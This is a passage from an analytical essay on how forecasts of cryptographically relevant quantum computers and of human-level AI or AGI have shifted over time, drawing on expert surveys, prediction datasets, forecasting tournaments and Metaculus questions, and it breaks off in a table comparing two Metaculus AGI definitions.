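The wording of the question has stayed the same, and the reports for 2022 to 2024 print the raw counts, so anyone can recalculate the averages. A constant bias in who gets invited would not change the date slope, but a growing bias would. Mosca and Piani note that more of their academic respondents now have roles in companies, some of which they founded, and people raising money for quantum computers have a reason to expect them sooner.

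### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The latest survey was partly out of date when it appeared in March 2026. Ivezic points out that several papers that sharply cut the estimated number of qubits needed came out after the experts had answered. The experts might have predicted earlier dates if they had seen those papers.

Forecasts from hardware trends are still later than the experts' dates. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a June study of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, combines the two. In its hardware model, the number of available qubits doubles every 1 to 2.5 years and the number required halves every 4 to 20 years, which gives dates centered near 2052. The expert surveys center near 2038 to 2040. Weighting the two equally produces a distribution with two peaks and a median near 2046, in the trough between them, so the median is not an especially likely year under either method. A small shift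 in weight toward either peak could move the median by several years, even with little new information.

Companies' dates are earlier. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) calculates that, if they kept to their hardware roadmaps, IBM could break RSA-2048 in 2034, IonQ in 2033 and QuEra in 2028. The researchers consider the roadmaps too optimistic, especially QuEra's. The consultancy Forrester has also brought its date forward, in *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely — And So Is Q‑Day*, where "Q-day" means the day quantum computers can break current encryption. The "likely" in the title is stronger than the text, which calls practical machines "plausible" by 2030.

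The clearest revision by a government body came in January 2025, when the BSI, Germany's information-security office, cut its estimate from 20 years to 16, largely because of Google's results in error correction. The BSI called this estimate conservative. A reader on the mailing list took that to mean that cautious organizations should prepare for a machine by 2040, while cautious investors shouldn't count on one. Bashiri, who works at the BSI, replied that it meant a machine was highly probable within 16 years, so the BSI's median must be earlier than 2041. According to Ivezic, the next update, in December 2025, gives an estimate of 15 years, which leaves the main date unchanged. It also allows for about 10 years if a newer family of error-correcting codes performs well, and another reader asked what evidence supported that.

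Government deadlines for replacing encryption have moved too, but they are not forecasts. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports that the planned date for retiring RSA on American military networks moved five years earlier, less than six months after the first replacement standards came out in 2024. The European Union wants critical infrastructure converted by the end of 2030, and Canada wants the same for its high-priority federal systems by the end of 2031. These dates are years before the experts' median because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them later, so a deadline of 2030 is compatible with a median of 2040. Under Mosca's rule, an organization is at risk if the years its data must stay secret plus the years it needs to convert its systems exceed the years until a CRQC. If the data must stay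 secret for ten years and conversion takes five, a CRQC 14 years away would arrive a year too soon.

Forecasters are also beginning to change the target. Shaw, in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, argues that the focus on RSA-2048 now looks misguided, because recent work suggests that quantum computers will be able to break ECC-256, a widely used form of elliptic-curve encryption, much sooner. Even if he is right about the danger, a forecaster who switches from RSA-2048 to ECC-256 will give an earlier date without having changed their view of the hardware. The date also depends on whether the forecast is for a public or a secret attack. Bernstein's 2032 is for a public demonstration, and he thinks the first secret attack will probably come in 2029.

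Until recently, a forecaster could use the factoring of a large RSA number as a sign of quantum progress. In 2026, people using AI made advances in factoring such numbers on ordinary computers, so a forecast of when a particular number will be factored now mixes two technologies unless the question specifies a quantum computer, as Mosca and Piani's does. On a platform whose question lacks that condition, the forecast date could move years earlier even if forecasters' views on quantum computers stay the same.

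## AI predictions before 2020: was human-level AI always twenty years away?

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, much longer than they have for code-breaking quantum computers. The usual summary is that AI has always been about 20 years away. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) was more cautious. Judging by eye from a chart of past forecasts, he thought the median predicted date had moved about one year later each calendar year, while staying 10 to 50 years ahead. He suspected that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive choose a date in that range because less than 10 years seems rash and more than 50 seems overconfident.

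Most of the predictions discussed here date from before 2013, when no machine could hold a decent conversation, and they don't show how forecasters have behaved since 2020.

### Early promises and a long silence

In a companion study, Muehlhauser traced famous early predictions to their sources. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep some jobs that involve rough surroundings or face-to-face service, so he may not have meant human-level AI. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected human-level AI within eight years. Minsky denied having said so, and the article was carelessly written, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

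The mathematician I. J. Good gave dates repeatedly, so his forecasts can be compared over time. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which centers on 1979. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any human around 1994, give or take ten years. His horizon was therefore 20 years, then 16, then 24. Between 1962 and 1970 his predicted date moved 16 years later in 8 years, a date slope of 2. However, the three forecasts describe somewhat different machines.

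Many of Good's contemporaries expected a longer wait. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent thought computers would reach adult human intelligence within 20 years. Another 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50.

After that, hardly anyone seems to have published a date. The collection Muehlhauser examined has only three predictions from between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Investors were enthusiastic about AI in the early 1980s, but mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. For about two decades, there are too few forecasts to tell whether people expected human-level AI in 20 years.

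### Ninety-five predictions

The best-known evidence that people habitually predict human-level AI in 20 years comes from Armstrong and Sotala (2012), *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had gathered 257 predictions about AI from the literature. Many had no date, and some were arguments that AI is impossible. Armstrong and Sotala kept the 95 that gave a time for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range and the median expert's date for a group of experts. If a prediction gave a date only for a weaker AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged, because the two kinds were about equally common.

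AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* (2015) points out that these rules could assign dates 50 years apart to "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years", although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

Armstrong and Sotala then calculated the horizon of each prediction. The most common was 16 to 25 years, which they round to "15 to 25". It appeared in 21 of the 62 predictions they took to be from experts and 13 of the 33 others, or 36 percent of the total. One explanation they considered is that researchers prefer dates about 20 years off, which are close enough to make their work sound relevant but too distant to embarrass them during their careers. They called the clustering of expert predictions weak evidence of such a preference. Most predictions fell outside this range, and experts often disagreed by 50 years.

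They also concluded that experts seemed to predict no differently from non-experts, and that the 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same spread of horizons as the rest. They inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as earlier ones.

### The column that didn't mean "expert"

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column identifying experts. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used for this seems to have recorded how each person reached the prediction, with entries such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". The label "expert authority" appears on 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Sotala agreed that this must be what happened.

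An AI researcher who based a forecast on a model of computing power would therefore have counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions might have counted as an expert. Moravec, Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil appear in both groups. Such duplicates make up just over 10 percent of the data, but they help explain why the groups looked so similar.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by what the forecasters did for a living. This time he counted horizons of 10 to 25 years.

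| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but people working directly on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years ahead. That doesn't show that they knew more, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it.

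The clustering around 20 years remains after the correction because it doesn't depend on who was an expert, and the wide disagreement remains too. Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason, independent of the spreadsheet, to distrust these forecasts. Experts tend to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and people who forecast AGI decades ahead get almost no such feedback.

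The argument from failed predictions has a separate flaw, which AI Impacts explains in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. Suppose that forecasters in 1980, 1990 and 2000 divide evenly among horizons of 10, 20 and 30 years, and human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2010. All three groups of 10-year predictions have failed, but only two of the 20-year groups and one of the 30-year groups have. Half of the failures had a 10-year horizon, compared with a third of all the predictions, even though forecasters chose horizons the same way each time. If the failures and the full collection have a similar mix of horizons, earlier and later forecasters probably chose theirs differently. With only 15 failures, though, the similarity could be chance.

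### A common horizon and a constant one

Even if 20 years is the most common horizon in a collection of predictions, the horizon may not have stayed constant. If everyone had always expected AI in 2030, predictions made from 2005 to 2014 would all have horizons between 16 and 25 years, yet the date slope would be 0. The real collection partly resembles this example, since its median predicted date was 2030 and many of its predictions were recent.

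People still confuse constant forecast horizons with shrinking ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes a bias toward horizons of 15 to 25 years regardless of when forecasters are asked. It also describes expert forecasts moving from mid-century toward the near term over the past five years, which couldn't happen if the horizon were fixed.

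To check whether the horizon had changed, AI Impacts cut the collection to 65 predictions by removing duplicates, summaries of large surveys, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. For each remaining forecaster, it recorded the earliest year by which the person implied that AI was more likely than not. The correlation between the year of a prediction and its horizon was 0.13. A constant horizon would give a correlation of zero, so if anything the horizon got slightly longer. But extreme values can distort a correlation, and the collection includes a forecast made in 2012 for the year 3012.

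The data are too uneven to calculate a slope for each decade. Only six predictions date from before 1980, and 23 of the 65 come from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts instead compared the periods before and after 2000. The table shows the median dates, with the number of forecasters in parentheses.

| Group | Before 2000 | 2000 onward |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1988 (7) | 2051 (16) |
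| AGI researchers | – | 2033 (13) |
| Futurists | 2031 (8) | 2030 (6) |
| Everyone else | 2036 (3) | 2101 (6) |
| All | 2024 (18) | 2042 (41) |

The overall median predicted date moved 18 years later. The middle prediction in the earlier period was made in about 1993 or a little after, and the middle one in the later period in about 2011, so the date slope is roughly 1. That matches the joke, but a sound forecaster who assumed a constant hazard (the same chance of arrival each year, if it hasn't happened yet) would produce the same slope.

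However, the overall slope of 1 comes from pooling groups with very different records. The futurists' predicted date hardly moved, so their slope was about 0. The AI researchers' predicted date moved 63 years further into the future in a collection that covers only about 60 years, so their slope was above 1. The later period also includes 13 AGI researchers, while the earlier one has none. No one can demonstrate a constant horizon for any of these groups.

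Most of the slippage in AI researchers' predictions comes from a few early optimists. All six predictions from before 1980 had horizons shorter than the collection's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

Surveys give a less dramatic result. In 1972, the median answer was between 20 and 50 years away, or 1992 to 2022. In a survey of the 100 most-cited living AI scientists, published in 2014, the median was 2050. The predicted date therefore moved later by 0.7 to 1.4 years per calendar year, depending on where the 1972 median fell within its range. The two surveys also differed in wording and respondents. Surveys with repeated questions began to solve this problem only in 2016.

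Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, thought the complaint about a 20-year bias was weak but distrusted the predictions for other reasons. Most seemed to be gut reactions, and people meant different things by "human-level AI".

### Just in time for the forecaster

Some also suspect that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, each person's date fell around their own seventieth birthday. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that nobody kept the data.

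The law that people predict AI for around the end of their own lives can be tested by comparing forecasters' ages with their horizons. If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted AI for that year, a 30-year-old would say 50 years and a 60-year-old would say 20, and the correlation between age and horizon would be −1. In AI Impacts' data it is −0.017, which is almost zero. Armstrong and Sotala tested 55 predictions differently and found that only 12, or 22 percent, were within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About a fifth would fall that close by chance if the gaps between the two dates were spread evenly over 50 years.

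AI Impacts notes that the law might still hold for predictions about mind copying, which would save a person from death much more directly than human-level AI would.

### Platt's law

The writer Charles Platt proposed a different rule, that any forecast of strong AI puts it 30 years after the forecast. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, used it against a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra had used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, and then estimated when someone could afford it. Her median was about 2050. Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected mainly that machines use computation so differently from brains that such comparisons are useless. He also suggested that the model had enough adjustable assumptions to produce any date that sounded reasonable,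 and that a date 30 years away had sounded reasonable for decades.

In Yudkowsky's essay, which is written as a dialogue, the report's imagined defenders reply that their method would also have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years. If so, it would have given a horizon of about 50 years in 2000, and it matched Platt's law in 2020 only because 2050 happened to be 30 years away. One forecast isn't enough to tell whether a method keeps predicting the same date or the same number of years ahead.

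The blogger Scott Alexander checked Platt's law in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). He cited Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in 2010, 22 years later. He also cited the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who said in 1993 that it would arrive within 30 years, but Vinge knew of the law and may have been joking. His third example was Kurzweil, who in 2001 gave a date of 2023, again 22 years later. This example is doubtful because Kurzweil's date was for a $1,000 computer with the processing power of a brain, and he expected AI itself to come later.

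Alexander also reported a test by the researcher Matthew Barnett on AI Impacts' data. A straight line fitted to all the predictions didn't match Platt's law well. When Barnett removed every date after 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, the match improved and the median horizon was 25 years. Alexander concluded that the average predicted date has moved about one year per year if we compare 1960 with the present, but not obviously since 1980.

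Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, raised a more basic objection in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, which was that "a few decades" may have been a good forecast for the past few decades. At the time he expected transformative AI around 2060, and by that standard he thought Moravec's 1988 prediction was impressively close, given how little anyone knew in 1988 about how to build such a machine. Whether the old forecasts were wrong depends on when AGI arrives. Someone who said "30 years" in 1999 was predicting 2029, which could still be right.

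Platt's law has not matched forecasts well since. In 2026 it would put strong AI in 2056, but in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that most of the discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

### Forecasters who kept their date

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and he repeated the date in a 2024 book. His horizon was 30 years at first, which matches Platt's law, and is now about three. He gives no range around the date, so readers cannot calculate how far it should have slipped while he waited.

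Kurzweil's example does not show that people who stick to a date are good forecasters. Anyone who had stuck to Good's prediction of 1978 or Moravec's of 2010 would have been wrong, and we remember the fixed dates that can still come true.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made a forecast detailed enough to check more closely. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), a yearly forecast on his blog, put the most likely year for human-level AGI at 2025 and the average at 2028, with a 90 percent chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. He left the forecast unchanged at the end of 2011. A log-normal curve (a bell curve stretched toward later dates) with that peak and average has a median of about 2027. If Legg had learned only that AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, the median would have moved to 2030 or 2031.

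Around then, he told an interviewer that there was a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He meant an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. If he meant the same thing in 2009, his median moved only one year in 16, and progress in AI had offset two or three years of expected slippage. But he put "full AGI", which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later, in 2031 to 2034. If that was his original target, his date slipped by four to seven years, a slope of 0.25 to 0.44, and he may have been able to keep saying 2028 without any progress that offset the expected slippage.

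## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in nearly the same words. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that no major disruption holds up science. It adds, "Think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could arrive before anyone used it.

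In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes a second round with authors from the same two conferences. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues expanded the survey from two venues to six and offered $50 for taking part. All three rounds included questions about the full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

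| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| HLMI, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labor, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The median date for HLMI moved one year earlier in the six years to 2022, a date slope of about −0.2. It moved another 13 years earlier in the next 14 months, a slope of about −11. Over the whole period, the slope was −1.9.

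AI Impacts originally reported the 2022 median as 2059 and wrote that the timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016. This referred to the horizon, which fell from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years were the time that passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only about two years earlier.

Even so, a forecast date that doesn't change for six years implies some good news. Suppose one person in 2016 had held the average forecast of a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 50 percent chance by 2061. If we draw a Weibull curve through those two points, six years of waiting moves the median to about 2065 and the 10 percent date to about 2030. The 2022 respondents gave a median of 2060 and a 10 percent date of 2029. Waiting alone roughly explains the change in the 10 percent date, but something offset four or five years of slippage in the median.

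### The jump in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the second and third rounds, so the researchers had major new developments to react to. Grace and colleagues tested the shift among respondents who gave their forecasts as years, and found that chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 10,000 tries.

A change in who answered is harder to rule out, since most respondents were new each time. Forecasts varied widely by region in 2016, when respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74. If that gap had persisted, a moderate rise in the share of Asian-educated respondents could have moved the median by a decade. But by 2023 the Asian-educated group expected HLMI only 11 years earlier than everyone else, so at that year's gap, even replacing one group entirely with the other would not produce a 13-year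 shift. Recruiting from a wider range of venues in 2023 also made little difference.

In 2022 AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed its first survey, to compare their answers over time, but its summary of the 2022 results doesn't include the comparison.

Most of the invited researchers didn't respond. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may overrepresent people optimistic about the field. *FAQ*, Grace's (2025) defense of the method, reports one bias in the other direction. People who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner but were only 84 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee. The invitations didn't mention HLMI or risk, and 95 percent of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few people can have dropped out because they disliked the subject.

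AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts doesn't seem to have published them. The longest consistent record of AI researchers' forecasts therefore ends in October 2023, more than three years ago.

### From thousands of answers to one date

The analysts fit a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers, then average the curves' probabilities for each future year. The published median is the year in which this average reaches 50 percent.

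Analysts can't usefully average the years respondents give, because some people answer "never", which the analysts record as 100 million years. Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among respondents who gave years, the average wait for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

A milder side effect of averaging probabilities is that a minority can dominate the early part of the curve. Among respondents who gave probabilities for HLMI, the median estimate of the chance within ten years was 10 percent, but the average was 18 percent because at least 15 percent of them said 50 percent or more. The survey's 10 percent date therefore depends heavily on the researchers who expect HLMI soonest.

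The gamma curve distorts individual answers but hardly affects the group result. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's answers. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. The respondents who gave probabilities for HLMI averaged 35 percent within 20 years and 55 percent within 40. A straight line between those averages reaches 50 percent after about 35 years, and the fitted curves gave 34.

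### Years or probabilities, tasks or occupations

In every round, asking for probabilities instead of years produced later dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the surveys' combined figures weight both equally. Even the longer 2023 figure, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 figure of 37 years, so the question format can't explain why the forecast shortened between the two surveys.

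The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations was about 70 years in 2023 and more than 60 years in the earlier rounds. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Grace and colleagues also suggest that some respondents may not have thought of physical work until they were asked about occupations, or may have forecast adoption despite instructions not to.

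The 2116 date is much less reliable than the 2047 one. Respondents who gave years said, at the median, that full automation had an even chance of arriving within 70 years. Those who gave probabilities put the chance within 50 years at only 10 percent at the median and 25 percent on average. They weren't asked about later years, so the date at which their curves reach 50 percent depends on the curve shape the analysts chose. Such a distant date also moves easily. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, it only has to rise from 4.8 to 7.2 percent per decade to shorten the median wait from 142 years to 93, as happened between 2022 and 2023.

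The survey also provides a third, indirect forecast. Researchers estimated how much of the progress needed to reach human level in their own area had happened since they started working in it. If that pace continues, the median area will reach human level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24-year forecast for HLMI than to the 93-year forecast for full automation, which is some reason to take the HLMI answers more seriously.

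Adamczewski nevertheless thinks the two questions belong together, partly because news reports and other writing mention the HLMI date far more often. He gets an even chance by 2073 when he combines the answers on tasks and occupations and uses the median respondent's probability instead of the average. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. The same 2023 survey can support headline dates of 2047, 2073 and 2116.

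### Does the trend survive?

Between 2022 and 2023 the date slope was about −11 for HLMI and −41 for full automation. An odd wording that always added the same number of years to a forecast would not affect the slope, so it could not explain this difference.

The two results agree much better if the question's wording multiplies the horizon rather than adding a fixed number of years to it. The horizon for HLMI, which is defined by tasks, fell from 38 years to 24, and the horizon for full automation, which is defined by occupations, fell from 142 to 93. Both shrank by just over a third, even though the forecast dates for machines being able to do all human work differ by decades between the two questions.

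The two questions don't show the same agreement over the previous six years. From 2016 to 2022 the HLMI horizon shrank by about 16 percent while the full-automation horizon grew by about 16 percent. The date slopes were −0.2 for HLMI, whose predicted date barely moved, and 4.3 for full automation, well above the slope of 1 implied by the joke about fusion's constant horizon. Only 97 people answered the full-automation question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so the apparent slippage could be mostly noise. The surveys establish a sharp move toward earlier dates in 2023 but no trend before it, and one jump isn't enough to estimate how fast the dates have moved since.

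Forecasts for narrower tasks also moved earlier, but by less. Both rounds asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a best-selling novel. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. Most of these tasks were forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates could not move much earlier. If a task was eight years away in the first round and its date was one year earlier in the second, held 14 months later, its horizon shrank by about 27 percent, which is not far from the change for HLMI.

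The researchers may also have underrated several years of progress, then revised their forecasts all at once when ChatGPT made it obvious. Nordhaus found that economic forecasters absorb news too slowly, and AI researchers could have done the same. Or they may have overreacted to one impressive product. Results from 2024 would help to distinguish these explanations, because researchers who had overreacted should have changed their forecasts to later dates.

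### Superforecasters in 2022

Knowing a lot about AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a four-month tournament on risks to humanity with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. Participants argued in teams and could win prizes for good explanations.

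*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports when superforecasters and experts expected "advanced AI". This meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews, and learn a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play. The median was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. Only nine of the experts who answered specialized in AI, and their median was also 2046. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

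The superforecasters have practice with probabilities, but their long-range AI forecasts also depend heavily on the wording of the question. They put the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists at 20.5 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2100. A straight line between those answers gives a median of about 2077. In a follow-up survey that offered no reward for accuracy, they gave only a 13 percent chance that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labor or transform the economy as much as that would. Yet 38 percent of them agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, while only 26 percent gave that stricter version of AGI at least an even chance by 2070.

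### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panelists gave dates for AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives the results.

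AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The standard is human performance in 2025, so workers who later improve by using AI don't raise the standard.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

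The date of 2050 applies only if the panel recognizes AGI this century, and there is a 20 percent chance that it won't. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8). Taking the midpoint between the 50 percent and 75 percent dates gives 2057 or 2058. This is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers, but an unconditional median from the same panel would probably be in the later 2050s.

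The returning panelists revised their forecast of AI's impact, although the title of the institute's article suggests that they revised their AGI dates. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Credit cards are at 7 on this scale, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who considered a "technology of the century" (level 8) the most likely outcome rose from 38 to 53 percent.

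Changes in membership can't explain this, because the same people answered both times. Across the panel, though, 74 percent of those who returned stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15 percent went up by more than one point and 11 percent went down by more than one point. These forecasts rate importance, so they can't be used to calculate a date slope. LEAP will produce a date slope for AGI only after it has repeated the AGI question.

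### A disputed question about 2030

People argued publicly about the wording of an earlier LEAP question. In the panel's first survey, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each description in 2030 as the best match for reality.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The survey offered no slower option, which might have nudged respondents toward expecting fast progress.

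One of the report's authors replied, in a personal capacity, that "best matching" already covered slower outcomes and that the panel had other questions with a wider range. The author added that some people thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario. Bouchard, in a comment on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, put the chance of that scenario coming true by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. That estimate now looks much too low, at least for software. In May 2026, while wave 8 was still open, the independent evaluator METR found that an Anthropic model could succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take experts about three hours. Still, the exchange shows how much people can disagree even about what AI can do now.

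The institute also misinterpreted the answers, at first reporting that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The experts had predicted that 23 percent of panelists would choose the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal explained why these differ. Someone might think that rapid progress has a 23 percent chance, and that the panel has a 90 percent chance of mostly choosing "rapid" if it happens and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. That person would put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36 percent. The share of panelists choosing "rapid" is a third quantity. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question, so nobody can be sure what the 23 percent represents.

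The institute corrected its report. It defended the format, saying it can score a prediction about the panel's verdict in 2030 even if people still disagree then about how fast progress was. It also said the mistake didn't affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that one question didn't invalidate the rest.

Some of this criticism applies to the AGI date in wave 8, because that date is when the panel would agree that AGI exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, and expects colleagues to dispute it for another five years, should answer 2045. The confusion about vote shares doesn't arise, since the question asked for a probability and set a clear threshold of more than half the panel.

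### Why the date in 2026 is no earlier than in 2023

Experts on the 2026 panel gave a date three years later than the 2023 survey's date for HLMI, or about ten years later without the "if" condition. This is odd after nearly three years of rapid progress.

The differences between the definitions mostly make this harder to explain. HLMI must do every task, including physical work, more cheaply than human labor. LEAP's AGI doesn't have to do physical work, and it can fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost five times as much as human labor. Anyone applying both definitions should therefore expect LEAP's AGI first, apart from any delay before a company sells the system and the panel accepts it.

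The framing could matter more than these formal differences. LEAP asks panelists to consider every non-physical occupation, and in the AI Impacts surveys the word "occupation" was associated with dates 70 years later. LEAP's date is about six decades earlier than the 2023 date for full automation and about 15 to 23 years earlier than Adamczewski's combined date of 2073. Whether experts' dates have moved later since 2023 depends on which 2023 answer is used as the baseline.

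The respondents also differ. Those surveyed by AI Impacts all publish AI research, while LEAP also includes economists and policy researchers. Forecasts can vary widely depending on who is asked. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes an open online survey from 2025, in which self-selected participants gave a median of 2030 for machines better than humans at every cognitive task. That is 20 years before the LEAP experts' date for a broadly similar milestone.

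Part of the gap is probably real disagreement about AI. In October 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave medians of 2028 and 2040 for two versions of AGI. According to Hadshar, the tournament's "advanced AI" was harder to achieve than the first version and easier than the second. The superforecasters nevertheless gave a date of 2060, and a definition of intermediate difficulty can't explain a date 20 years after the later median.

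By 2026, the superforecasters on LEAP were giving 2047 for a milestone that sounds harder than the tournament's. The two dates shouldn't be used to calculate a slope, because the 2047 date is conditional on arrival this century and the group isn't the same. Still, superforecasters' dates have moved from much later than the experts' to slightly earlier. They may have had more to correct. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were among those who had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts had also expected progress to be slower than it was.

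## AGI dates on forecasting platforms and among regular forecasters

AI Impacts has published no survey results from after 2023, and the LEAP panel has asked for an AGI date only once. Two other sources show how forecasts have changed since 2023: Metaculus, where anyone can post a forecast and change it at any time, and a few people who follow AI closely and publish a new AGI date whenever they change their minds.

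### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus has two long-running AGI questions. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asks when a single system will pass four tests that a typical college graduate would find easy. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) opened seven months later, in August 2020, with harder tests.

| | Weakly general | General |
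|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win silver in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose the machine |
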